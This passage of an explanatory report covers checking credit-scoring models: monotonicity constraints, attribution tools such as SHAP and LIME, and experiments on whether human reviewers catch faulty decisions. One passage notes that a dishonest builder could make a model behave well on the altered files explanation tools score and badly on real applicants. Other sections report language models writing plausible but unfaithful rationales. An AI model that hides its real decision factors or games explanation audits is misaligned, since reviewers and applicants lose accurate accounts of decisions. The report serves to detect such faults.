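A lender can also prevent violations while it builds the model. Common programs for building tree-based models, including XGBoost, let the builder require that predicted risk never rise, or never fall, as a numerical input increases. For example, if risk must never rise with income, the program might consider splitting applicants with under a year in their jobs at an income of £50,000. It rejects the split if the higher earners would get a higher predicted risk. It also limits the values that later splits can assign on each side, so that a lower branch can't reverse the order. If every tree satisfies the rule, so does their sum.

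An additive model works more like a scorecard. It has a separate function for each input, or for a small group of inputs, and adds up the results. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built one from the FICO home-equity data. One of its inputs is an external risk estimate, on which a high number means low risk. Any applicant with a recorded estimate starts at −1.094 risk points and then collects points for each threshold they fall below:

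| Estimate below | Points added |
|---|---|
| 81 | 0.768 |
| 76 | 0.595 |
| 71 | 0.748 |
| 64 | 0.782 |

An applicant with an estimate of 73 falls below two of the thresholds and ends with 0.269 points, while one with 33 falls below all four and ends with 1.799. During training, the researchers required the added points to be zero or more, so a lower estimate can never reduce the risk. Missing values have their own points, which this requirement doesn't cover. A lender using such a model would need a separate rule for cases like Nadia's missing card limit.

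A model can obey the rules for each single input and still break the rules that compare inputs. Chen and Ye trained an additive model on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers, and made it obey the single-input rules and the comparison rule for cases where the two inputs have equal counts. The model gave 3.4 risk points to a borrower with one payment more than 90 days late and two payments 60 to 89 days late. It gave 3.9 to a borrower with one payment more than 90 days late, one 60 to 89 days late and one only 30 to 59 days late. Under this model, a borrower who had just missed a payment could improve their score by waiting another month to pay.

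Chen and Ye corrected this by using one joint function for all three kinds of late payment, which gave the first borrower 3.2 points and the second 3.1, with about the same accuracy. However, they enforced the rules by penalizing violations during training, and they acknowledge they can't yet certify that none remain. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, writes that penalties reduce violations but don't rule them out, and that the remaining ones are hard to audit.

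### What a constraint guarantees

A built-in constraint holds for every applicant, including those with combinations of facts absent from the training data. But it guarantees only that the prediction won't move in the wrong direction when an input changes. A model that gave everyone a default probability of 5% would be useless, yet it would obey all four rules in this section. Tan found a milder version of this problem in tests on artificial data, where the predictions of some tree-based models stopped changing once inputs were more extreme than those in the training data.

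Nor does a constraint correct bad data. A monotonic model would still refuse Nadia because of her missing card limit.

The guarantee can also fail if the lender constrains only the final model. Tan (2026) explains in a second paper, *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, that every step from the raw data to the score has to preserve the direction. Average card use over six months does so, but a trend may not. Suppose Omar's card use rose from 20% in January to 60% in June. If it had started at 50%, he would have owed more in January but shown a smaller increase, and a model that penalizes rising card use might have treated him as safer. Tan therefore uses trends only for diagnosis and keeps them out of the score, even when they are informative.

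### The cost in accuracy

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on how monotonicity constraints affect predictive performance. It compares tree-based models built with and without the constraints on five public datasets, using three programs and keeping everything else in each comparison the same.

He measured accuracy with AUC and the Brier score. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid, so 50% is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The losses below are percentages of the unconstrained model's result, averaged over the three programs.

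| Dataset | Training records | Constrained inputs | Loss in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

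Constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. The reduction was largest on the Polish data, where Koklev constrained many inputs and had only a moderate number of records. The 12.9% rise in the Brier score there matters because a lender with a fixed cut-off needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. But that dataset covers companies, and the datasets in the first two rows are more like those of a consumer lender with a million applications a year.

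For comparison, Biecek and colleagues tested models on later Polish Credit Bureau data held out of training. Their best tree-based model had an AUC about 1.5 percentage points higher than their best logistic regression, the method behind most scorecards. (Their Gini scores of 0.67 and 0.64 convert to AUCs of 83.5% and 82%.) If constraints reduced predictive performance as little for a large lender as they did in Koklev's two largest datasets, the lender could keep most of that advantage. The datasets differ, so the lender would have to run the comparison on its own data. It should also check the loss in performance for different groups of applicants, because a small average loss could hide a large one for a few groups.

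When Koklev deliberately reversed the directions of the rules in one of the programs, the average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% with the correct directions to 8.6%, and it reached 21.2% on Give Me Some Credit. A sharp fall in accuracy is therefore a useful warning that someone has chosen the wrong direction, but not a reliable one, since the loss on the Polish data was only 1.6 times as large with the reversed rules as with the correct ones.

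### When the rule and the data disagree

Sometimes a surprising pattern is real. When Bücker and colleagues built the scorecard described earlier, they found the default rate didn't move steadily with the number of months since an applicant's last missed payment. The competition that supplied the data required a steady trend, so they merged two neighbouring bands of months by hand. This removed the violation but gave applicants in the two bands the same points despite their different default rates.

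Researchers disagree about whether a lender should ever relax a monotonicity constraint. Tan treats monotonicity as a commitment and rejects any model that breaks it, however accurate. Koklev advises relaxing a constraint that doesn't fit the data.

The answer should depend on why the lender adopted the rule. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) defends giving more weight to recent missed payments partly on the moral grounds that people should have a chance to improve. The severity rule also removes an incentive to pay later. Default rates don't count against either reason. But if a lender adopts the income rule only because it believes higher earners are safer, it should change its mind when good evidence shows otherwise.

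The lender should first check whether an input is missing. Suppose the invented lender's high-earning borrowers in new jobs do default more often, because many are contractors with irregular work. If the model had an input for contract work, the income rule might hold separately for contractors and permanent staff. The original violation would then have come from unknowingly comparing the two groups.

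Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because some inputs can't change alone. If Ben owes £10,000 and his income rises from £40,000 to £52,000, his debt falls from 25% of his income to about 19%. A test that changed his income but left the ratio at 25% would score an applicant who couldn't exist. The software has to recalculate any input that depends on the one it changes.

Other inputs, such as age and years in a job, are only loosely linked. Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, studied 4,445 short-term loans in the UK. They warn that charts showing a model's average output as one input changes, which are common, can include applicants who are very unlikely to exist. They also used charts that measure the effect of small changes among applicants who already have similar values. These are more realistic, but they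 still show averages, which can hide a fault that affects a few people, so the lender also needs to test individual files.

Discarding every unlikely combination would be a mistake. In an example from Chen and Ye, no past borrower has one moderately late payment and one very late payment. An additive model fits all the existing data perfectly but gives that combination a 50% chance of default, higher than the 40% it gives two very late payments. The fault would have no effect until such a borrower applied. A lender could discard only the impossible combinations and list violations among rare but possible applicants separately.

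Experts also dispute some of the rules. Koklev leaves age unconstrained because its relationship with risk is often U-shaped. The number of credit accounts is also hard to constrain, because having few can mean either that someone borrows little or that lenders know little about them. When a lender can't justify a direction for an input, it can still apply the stability rule or look for sudden jumps that nobody can explain.

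### What people still have to decide

People have to choose the rules. Chen, Lin and colleagues consider monotonicity essential to meeting the legal requirements for lending models, whereas Tan calls the strict version, which covers every input, a choice rather than a regulatory requirement. The lender therefore needs to record its own reasons for each rule.

Koklev's procedure is a reasonable starting point. He looked for an economic reason and support in earlier research, then checked the direction using only the training data. He also confirmed that the numbers in each column meant what he thought they did. That last check is easy to forget, but if one data supplier codes a clean payment record as 0 and another codes it as 9, a rule that is right for the first supplier's data will be backwards for the second's.

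People can also decide which of a model's discoveries to use. Gadzinski and Castello started with a short decision tree, used neural networks to look for combinations of facts that it had missed, and chose two to add. One indicated that a permanent job reduced risk only if the applicant also had positive savings, so the researchers added a savings check for applicants with permanent jobs. A reader can see that rule in the finished tree and challenge it.

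Finally, someone has to decide whether a violation is an acceptable exception or a fault. If the invented lender lets its model break the income rule for people in new jobs, model reviewers should record the evidence, the applicants affected and a date for checking the exception again. If they decide that the violation is a fault, they have to correct the model and decide what to do about the people it has already refused. A case reviewer can help Carla once the software shows Ben's result beside hers, but correcting only her decision would leave the fault in place for the next applicant.

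## Giving the reviewer an explanation that can be checked

Software found the fault in Carla's case by scoring altered copies of thousands of files. A case reviewer normally has one file and one default probability, and needs an explanation of how the model got from the file to the probability. Lenders can generate several kinds of explanation, each of which reveals some faults and misses others. Any explanation can also be wrong, so the reviewer needs a way to check it before relying on it.

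### Four kinds of explanation

An attribution gives how many points each input contributed. It is good for finding bad data if the reviewer can see where the input came from. Nadia's attribution would show a large contribution from card use of 95%, which looks like an ordinary reason for a refusal. The reviewer could spot the missing card limit if the screen also showed how the software calculated the 95%.

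In *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation*, a position paper from the US bank Capital One, Chen (2018) argues for using explanations to "debug" lending. Chen cites a US Federal Trade Commission study in which 5% of consumers had errors on their credit reports that could lead to worse loan terms. Chen also hypothesizes that people find directly measurable inputs, such as salary, easier to understand than composite ones, such as a risk band from another model. Direct inputs are easier to check, because a reviewer can compare a salary with a payslip.

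A counterfactual is the smallest change to the file that would reverse the decision. For the invented lender, the software looks for an altered file x′ that makes the distance d(x, x′) as small as possible while keeping p(x′) at or below 8%. Counterfactuals can expose faulty logic. Carla's, for example, might show that she would be approved if her income fell to Ben's level. But a lender that writes counterfactuals as advice for applicants may limit the search to improvements, which would miss this one. For reviewers, the software should search in both directions. It can easily verify a counterfactual by making the change and scoring the file again.

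Similar past cases help a reviewer judge whether the lender is being consistent. Arya and colleagues describe a program called ProtoDash that selects past applicants who resemble the new one and gives each a weight. In their example, a loan officer checks an approval by looking at similar people whom the lender also approved. That may reassure the officer, but to find an inconsistency the officer would need to see similar people who were refused. If the program finds hardly anyone similar, the model may have had too few such applicants in its training data to score this one reliably. A tree-based model doesn't look up earlier applicants when it scores a new one, so past cases don't show how it produced the score.

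If the model has a readable rule, the reviewer can read it, which is especially useful for seeing what the model leaves out. In the experiment by Belton and colleagues, anyone who read the decision tree could see that it did not use the applicant's £180,000 income. A simple tree that only imitates a complex model, like the one Sharma and Wehrheim trained, is less reliable because it can differ from the real model on the file being reviewed.

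### How the comparison changes the main reason

Software often calculates attributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. SHAP is a widely used program for this. Suppose the invented lender refuses Priya, whose default probability is 14%, and its model uses only her card use and her number of recent credit searches. The figures here are also invented.

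The calculation needs to know what the model would estimate if it knew only some of Priya's facts. A model can't usually leave an input blank, so the software fills the gap with values from a comparison group, scores the resulting files and averages the scores. These are the results for two possible groups:

| Facts about Priya that the model knows | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
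|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 2% |
| Card use only | 9% | 4% |
| Credit searches only | 6% | 8% |
| Both | 14% | 14% |

Take the comparison with all applicants. The software adds Priya's facts one at a time, in each possible order:

- If it adds card use first, the estimate rises from 5% to 9%, which is 4 points. Credit searches then take it from 9% to 14%, which is 5 points.
- If it adds credit searches first, the estimate rises from 5% to 6%, which is 1 point. Card use then takes it from 6% to 14%, which is 8 points.

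An input's attribution is its average over the orders. Card use gets (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 points and credit searches get (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. With the starting 5%, these add up to Priya's 14%. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, give the general form for a model with m inputs:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here f(x) is the model's output, φ₀ is the starting value for the comparison group, and each remaining φ is the attribution for one input.

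When the comparison is with approved applicants, card use adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 4. Credit searches add 6 points if they come first and 10 if they come second, so they get 8. The total is again 14%, since 2 + 4 + 8 = 14.

Priya's main reason has changed from card use to credit searches, although neither she nor the model has changed. Both calculations are correct. Card use is the main reason she looks riskier than the typical applicant, while credit searches are the main reason she looks riskier than approved applicants. The second comparison seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. Whichever group the lender uses, it should choose that group in advance and show it to the reviewer. Otherwise someone could pick the group that produces the more convenient reason.

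The attributions also don't show how much of the score comes from the combination of inputs. Compared with all applicants, card use alone adds 4 points and credit searches alone add 1, but together they add 9. The other 4 points come from the combination, and the Shapley method splits them equally between the two inputs. A reviewer who sees only "6 and 3" can't tell that those figures include a combined effect. If an attribution looks odd, the reviewer should be able to see the four estimates behind it.

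Real models have too many inputs for anyone to try every order. With 21 inputs, there are about 51 billion billion orders. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) explained language models, which are slow to run, by sampling four orders per file. This took about 440 scores per file. At the speed Biecek and colleagues reported for a tree-based credit model, 440 scores would take less than a hundredth of a second, so most lenders could sample far more orders. They could also run the calculation twice on the same file and check that the main reasons stay the same.

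### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

Blattner and Spiess (2023) studied how well explanation tools work on lending models. They tested tools from seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, and several open-source tools. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests new financial technology, published the study as *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*.

The companies had to explain the same four models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, an XGBoost model, and a large neural network that used hundreds of items from credit reports. Four companies also supplied their own models. A credit bureau provided the data, which covered a representative sample of US consumers between 2009 and 2017.

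The researchers had no list of the true reasons for each refusal, so they tested the tools indirectly. They took the inputs a tool had identified for a refused applicant and looked at other applicants with similar credit characteristics. If the tool had found what drove the refusal, the model should tend to refuse those people too. The researchers also changed the identified inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far the default probability fell. They compared this fall with the effect of changing randomly chosen inputs, or inputs closely correlated with the identified ones.

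Some tools did well on both tests. Others did no better than selecting correlated inputs, or even random ones. A lender that used one of these weaker tools would give reasons that had little to do with its decisions. The difference between the best and worst tools was larger for complex models, and no tool was best at every task.

Beating random inputs is a weak test, and a tool that passes it may still put the reasons in the wrong order. The study also couldn't test how well the results translate into the reasons given in an applicant's letter, because the credit bureau had masked the descriptions of some inputs. The method is still useful because a lender can run it on its own model. The invented lender could take 1,000 refused applicants, improve the inputs that its tool identified, and see whether the default probabilities fall further than when it improves the same number of random inputs.

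The better tools mostly agreed, especially after the researchers grouped related inputs. A simple model might have one input for late mortgage payments, whereas a complex model has separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Two tools may identify different inputs from this set and still give much the same explanation.

Grouping makes sense in a letter to an applicant, but it could mislead a reviewer. If the model treats a payment 30 days late as worse than one 90 days late, it breaks the severity rule, and a single total for "late mortgage payments" would hide the fault. The reviewer should be able to see the individual items in each group.

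### When two methods disagree

LIME, another popular program, calculates attributions differently. It makes many randomly altered copies of a file, scores them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same file may give different answers. Bücker and colleagues also note that LIME's contributions, unlike SHAP's, don't add up to the model's prediction.

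Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP and LIME on a model they had trained with public data on 32,581 loan applications. They used SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50, then ranked the inputs by overall importance. The two top-ten lists shared eight inputs, but the top threes shared only one. LIME's most important input, owning a home, ranked 11th under SHAP.

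Lenders give applicants only a few reasons, so disagreement at the top of the list matters most. But these rankings cover many applicants at once, so they don't show how often one person would get different reasons. Pratama and Tseng also split home ownership into separate inputs for owning, renting and so on, which makes the kind of disagreement that grouping reduces more likely. Geng and colleagues group such inputs by adding up their attributions.

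Pratama and Tseng also worry that attributions are unstable. Income pushed the estimate in its more common direction for only 53% of applicants, which they compare to a coin flip. This isn't good evidence of a problem, because a perfectly logical model might produce a split near 50%. If a model always treats higher income as safer, then compared with the average applicant, income will count against people who earn less than average and in favour of people who earn more. A better test would compare applicants whose files differ only in income, as the monotonicity test does.

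More worryingly, they also found that altering the inputs by about 1% changed the default probability by 7.8 percentage points on average. That would be enough to move many of the invented lender's applicants across its cut-off. The fault is in the model, and even a perfect explanation of Nadia's file might no longer apply after a trivial correction to her income.

When two methods give different reasons, it would be better for a lender to test those reasons on the model than to average the rankings. If SHAP points to card use and LIME points to home ownership, the lender can change each one in the file and see what happens to the default probability. Pratama and Tseng averaged two different rankings and concluded that the result was a third ranking that neither method supported.

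### Faithful explanations of illogical models

If a model does something illogical, a faithful explanation of it should look odd, but Carla's case shows how much this depends on the comparison. Compared with Ben, whose file is the same except for income, her higher income accounts for the whole 1.5-point increase in default probability, which a reviewer would notice at once. But if she is compared with people who earn £30,000, and the model would have given her 9.5% at that income (invented figures), her actual income lowers the estimate by 0.6 points. Both attributions are correct, but only the comparison with Ben reveals the fault.

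*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. It uses SHAP to explain a tree-based model trained on most of a set of about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. In this model, a higher interest rate went with a *higher* predicted chance of repayment. Most people would expect the opposite, because lenders charge riskier borrowers more and higher rates make loans harder to repay.

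This might be a fault, but the model also had the grade that LendingClub gave each loan, which already contains much of the same information about risk. The attribution was still useful because it gave model reviewers something to investigate. They could raise the interest rate in a sample of files, recalculate the monthly payment, which was also an input, and score the files again.

An unfaithful explanation could have hidden the pattern. If the tool had given the expected reason, that a high interest rate counted against the borrower, the reviewer would have had no cause for concern. Likewise, an explanation that cited Carla's eight months in the job would look normal. Someone could even hide a pattern this way on purpose. Pratama and Tseng point out that SHAP and LIME both work by scoring altered files, which may not resemble those of real applicants. A dishonest builder could make a model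 behave well on the altered files and badly on real ones.

When a reason looks odd, either the explanation or the model may be wrong, and scoring the file again with that input changed helps to tell which. If lowering Carla's income reduces her predicted default probability, the explanation is right and the model needs attention.

A faithful explanation can also be incomplete. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a past default ranked 16th of 17 inputs in importance, although it was among the strongest inputs in a simple logistic regression on the same data. They attribute this to the loan grade, which already reflected past defaults. A letter that cited only the grade would describe the model correctly, but the applicant would learn very little about the decision from it. When an input is itself a rating, the reviewer needs to see what went into it.

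### Rationales written by language models

A list of attributions is hard to read, so some researchers have proposed using a language model to turn it into sentences. Language models are good at copying the list. Geng and colleagues gave three models (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) the ranked inputs for 500 loans and asked them to return the same ranking. They found one mistake in 3,000 outputs, where "past 2 years" had become "past 2 months".

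Geng and colleagues asked only for a list of names, but a written rationale also has to state whether each input raised or lowered the risk. Pratama and Tseng tested this with Phi-2, a small language model, which they told to describe the attributions in plain English. In the one case they published in detail, the applicant earned $92,000 a year, rented a home and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model put the chance of default at 94%.

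| Input | Attribution (positive means higher risk) | Effect on risk in the written rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | +0.118 | Higher |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | Higher |
| Income | −0.057 | Higher |
| Age | −0.009 | Higher |

The rationale had three of the four directions wrong and omitted by far the most important input. It also included age, which wasn't among the four main inputs the researchers had supplied. It still reads well, and a loan officer might agree that a venture loan is risky. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model relied on common beliefs about credit. The case shows that a lender can supply the right attributions, forbid additions and still get a false rationale. One case can't show how often this happens, though, and Phi-2 is far weaker than current models.

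They recommend three automatic checks on every rationale:

- Every input in the text must be on the list that the lender supplied.
- Each stated direction must match the sign of the attribution.
- The text must include the most important input.

Any of the three would have caught this rationale. When a rationale fails, the lender can use a standard template instead.

Results are much worse when the language model has to infer the reasons itself. Geng and colleagues gave the same three models an applicant's details and the default probability from an XGBoost model, but no attributions, and asked for the four most important inputs. On average, 10% to 23% of their choices matched SHAP's top four. Choosing four of the 24 inputs at random would match about 17%. With two worked examples in the prompt, the range rose to 20% to 38%. Newer models may do better, but the task is close to impossible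 in principle, because an applicant's details don't show how a particular credit model uses them.

A lender might also have a language model estimate the risk and then explain its own estimate. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri and colleagues tried this with four small open models. They asked each model whether each input would have a positive, negative or neutral effect on predicted repayment, then used SHAP to measure the effect it had. Each model correctly identified the effect of between 3 and 8 of the 12 numerical inputs, where guessing would get 4. The questions were about inputs in general rather than individual decisions, so the results are only a rough measure of how faithful a rationale for one applicant would be.

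Other researchers have developed ways to check such rationales. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) identifies which facts most affect a language model's answer and compares them with the facts in its explanation. Its tests, on question answering rather than lending, found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for factors that significantly change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its written reasoning. In one of its tasks, the model acts as a loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications. A lender could use the same idea to look for influences that a reviewer would be unlikely to find by reading the rationales.

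Even a true reason may not help the applicant much. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 language models on refusals under seven sets of rules for computer access and US public benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. The language model correctly cited the assets. If the family had reduced its assets and applied again, it would still have been refused because of the home.

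Across all the models, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason pointed to changes that would still have left the person refused. The strongest models' explanations pointed to changes that could reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons. But most of the models that reasoned before answering still had trouble when there were four or more independent reasons.

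Credit models usually add up many influences instead of applying separate rules, so these percentages don't apply to lending, but Arunkumar's method of catching the failures does. A second language model passed nearly all the reasons when it checked whether they were correct. A strong model did find the failures when Arunkumar asked it whether acting on the explanation would work. A lender can answer that question without a language model by changing the file and scoring it again. For Priya, the software could reduce her credit searches to a number she could reach within a year, then recalculate her default probability. If it is still above 8%, a letter that cites only her credit searches is accurate, but following it won't get her approved.

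## How well people spot wrong credit decisions

A faithful explanation helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with the decision. Belton and colleagues measured how often people notice such errors in an FCA experiment. The earlier example of the refused applicant with a £180,000 income came from that experiment.

### Five applications and four explanations

The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults through an online panel and built a decision tree from the FCA's credit-file data. Participants each saw five credit card applications in random order and imagined being the applicant. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know, and they earned money for each correct answer. The researchers told them that the algorithm could make mistakes but that the facts in the applicant's profile were true.

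FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) prints the messages that participants read. These are the main facts about the five applicants:

| Application | Income | Debt-collection accounts, past 24 months | Late payments, past 24 months | Card limit used | Decision | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40,000 | 0 | 0 | 11% | Approved | None |
| 2 | £21,117 | 4 | 1 | 96% | Refused | None |
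| 3 | £40,000 | 0, but the algorithm used 1 | 0 | 11% | Refused | Wrong input |
| 4 | £180,000 | 1 | 0 | 11% | Refused | Reliance on a single factor |
| 5 | £280,000 | 0 | 1 | 80% | Refused | Relevant factor ignored |

In application 4, the tree looked only at the debt-collection account. In application 5 it used four facts, but income wasn't one of them.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation:

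- A data description listed all six facts available to the algorithm, with the average for past applicants and the source of each fact. It warned that the algorithm didn't always consider all of them.
- An importance explanation listed only the facts the algorithm had used. It said how important each one was and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval.
- A combined explanation gave the importance information along with the averages and sources, again only for the facts the algorithm had used.
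- The fullest explanation added the exact decision rule to the combined one. For application 4, the rule was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt-collection accounts, which in practice means one or more.

### What people caught

The first three rows below are detection rates. The last three columns give the change from the data description, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Data description | Importance | Combined | Combined with rule |
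|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the wrong input | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged reliance on a single factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the ignored factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Average score on all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Said they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People were good at spotting wrong inputs whichever explanation they were given. They were much worse at spotting faulty logic, and did worst when the explanation gave the most detail about that logic.

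Participants who saw the rule were worse at telling faulty refusals from a sound one. False-challenge rates didn't differ significantly between explanations, which suggests that these participants weren't simply accepting more decisions of every kind. With the data description, 96% of participants accepted the sound approval and 94% accepted the sound refusal. The false-challenge rates were at most 4% and 6%, since the researchers also counted "I don't know" and missing answers as wrong.

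About 85% of them could identify the algorithm's most important factor, compared with 67% of those who had the data description. But only 34% correctly described the algorithm's role, which was to flag risky applications for a person to review, compared with 46% of the other group. This may be because a rule that ends in an instruction to reject looks like an automatic decision.

The FCA annex shows that participants rated how confident they would feel about disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong. The rise in confidence therefore means that the fuller explanations made people more willing to object, even though they also made people less likely to notice wrong decisions.

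Participants who challenged a decision also had to choose a reason from a list. With the data description, 69% of those who challenged the wrong input correctly blamed the data, so about 63% of the whole group both challenged the decision and named the fault. For the ignored factor, about 31% did both. With the rule, that fell to about 14%. The reason matters at a lender, because a reviewer who objects to the logic when the data is wrong may send the file to the wrong team. (For application 4, only 19% of challengers chose "over-reliance on one factor", but most of the others chose "failure to consider relevant information", which was also true.)

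The share of wrong decisions that a lender's reviewers catch would depend on which faults cause them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of every 100 wrong decisions at the invented lender come from wrong inputs and 20 from ignored factors. At the experiment's rates, reviewers would catch about 84 of the 100 with the data description and about 80 with the rule. If 20 came from wrong inputs and 80 from ignored factors, they would catch about 59 and 43.

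### Why more detail made people miss more

One of two hypotheses that Belton and colleagues call speculative is that people miss an error more easily when they have more material to check. In application 3, the data description had six rows to check, but the other explanations had only the row with the wrong number of debt-collection accounts. This may be why two of those explanations raised detection slightly. The researchers warn that the effect could reverse for an algorithm that uses more facts.

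The other hypothesis is that a stated rule encourages people to check whether the algorithm followed the rule instead of whether the rule is sound. In application 4, the rule rejects anyone with a debt-collection account, the applicant has one, and the algorithm rejected the application. Because the decision follows the rule, a participant may feel that the checking is done. To find the fault, the participant has to ask whether one such account should outweigh an income of £180,000.

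Some participants may have missed the fault simply because the lender's message didn't repeat the applicant's income. Everyone saw the income in the profile, but only the data description included it in the message, beside the average of £43,166. The other explanations left it out because the algorithm hadn't used it.

That can't explain the effect of the rule, though. The two combined explanations listed the same facts, and adding the rule still reduced detection from 71% to 59% for the single factor and from 36% to 31% for the ignored one. For the ignored factor, most of the total fall happened before the rule was added, so both causes may contribute.

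A lender could try showing reviewers the attributions together with the main facts the model did not use. Nobody in the experiment saw that combination, so it would need its own test.

### How far the results apply to a lender's staff

The participants were consumers judging applications they imagined were their own. An applicant has a reason to challenge a refusal, but a reviewer usually doesn't. All three faulty decisions were refusals, so someone who challenged every refusal and accepted the one approval would have scored 80%, close to the 82% average with the data description.

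Participants clearly weren't challenging decisions indiscriminately, because nearly all of them accepted the sound refusal. But that applicant had four debt-collection accounts, a low income and a credit card close to its limit, so few people would object to the refusal. The low false-challenge rate is therefore weak evidence of how reviewers would treat sound refusals near the invented lender's 8% cut-off. The experiment included no wrong approvals, so it didn't test how well people find those.

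The 92% detection rate for the wrong input depended on participants seeing the correct value in the applicant's profile. Nadia's reviewer would see card use of 95% but couldn't check it without her real limit. A real reviewer might do as well as the participants when a payslip contradicts the recorded income, but probably not when the faulty record is the only one.

For the logic faults, "incorrect" meant that the decision didn't match the researchers' prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. The applicant with an income of £280,000 had paid late once, had repaid only 2% of their credit and was using 80% of a £2,000 limit. Some participants who accepted that refusal may have disagreed with the researchers rather than overlooked a fault. Carla's case would make a clearer test, because her result breaks one of the lender's written rules.

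The model was also much simpler than those most reviewers would have trouble with. A tree that rejects people for one debt-collection account has a rule short enough to print, but the XGBoost model with 1,515 trees doesn't. The harm from showing a rule therefore matters mainly to lenders with simple models. The harm from showing importance is relevant to more lenders because attributions give similar information. However, participants saw words such as "most important" instead of numbers.

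Three of the five decisions were wrong, and participants knew that mistakes were possible. Mistakes should be far rarer at a real lender, which may make reviewers less alert. Underwriters also know more about credit than most consumers do, but they may have to review a hundred files a day. The percentages therefore don't reliably predict how well reviewers at any lender would do. The differences between explanations are better evidence, because the researchers assigned the explanations at random and kept the five decisions the same.

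### Seeing the formula made large mistakes harder to correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports similar results from a very different task. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its estimate. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-fact and eight-fact versions gave the same rounded estimate, except for one of the unusual apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

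The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One invented test apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom, and the model's estimate for it was far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula stayed closer to that estimate than those who didn't. Yet people who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates. As in the FCA experiment, knowing more about how a model works didn't help people notice when it was wrong. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, gave much the same results.

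The other two experiments suggest possible remedies. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before learning there was a model, and the researchers found no disadvantage from seeing the formula. In the fourth, some participants saw a message highlighting apartments with odd combinations of rooms, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared for them.

These results suggest that people who saw the formula had too much to look at and overlooked the odd layout. The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* adds another possible cause. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's estimate before giving their own. Those who knew the formula guessed well, so they already had too high a number in mind for the odd apartments.

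A lender could copy both remedies by asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the default probability, and by highlighting unusual files. In Carla's case, the monotonicity test would give reviewers a useful warning that the model would have approved her on a lower income. But a warning helps only with faults that the software can recognize. Also, the study's participants were again members of the public, this time pricing apartments.

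### Professional fraud analysts

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested three professional fraud analysts on their usual work, using past purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model normally approved low-risk purchases and rejected high-risk ones automatically, so the analysts mostly saw those in between, much as the invented lender's reviewers see applicants between 7% and 9%. About 15% of these purchases were fraudulent. The analysts could approve a purchase, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

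They reviewed 500 purchases with each of seven displays. Three included attributions from SHAP, LIME or a similar program, TreeInterpreter. Two others had fake explanations, one made of randomly chosen inputs and the other of obviously irrelevant ones, such as the last digit of the card number.

| What the analysts saw | Frauds caught | Genuine purchases treated as fraud | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
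| Purchase data only | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79 seconds |
| Data and the model's score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51 seconds |
| Score and SHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67 seconds |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 66 seconds |
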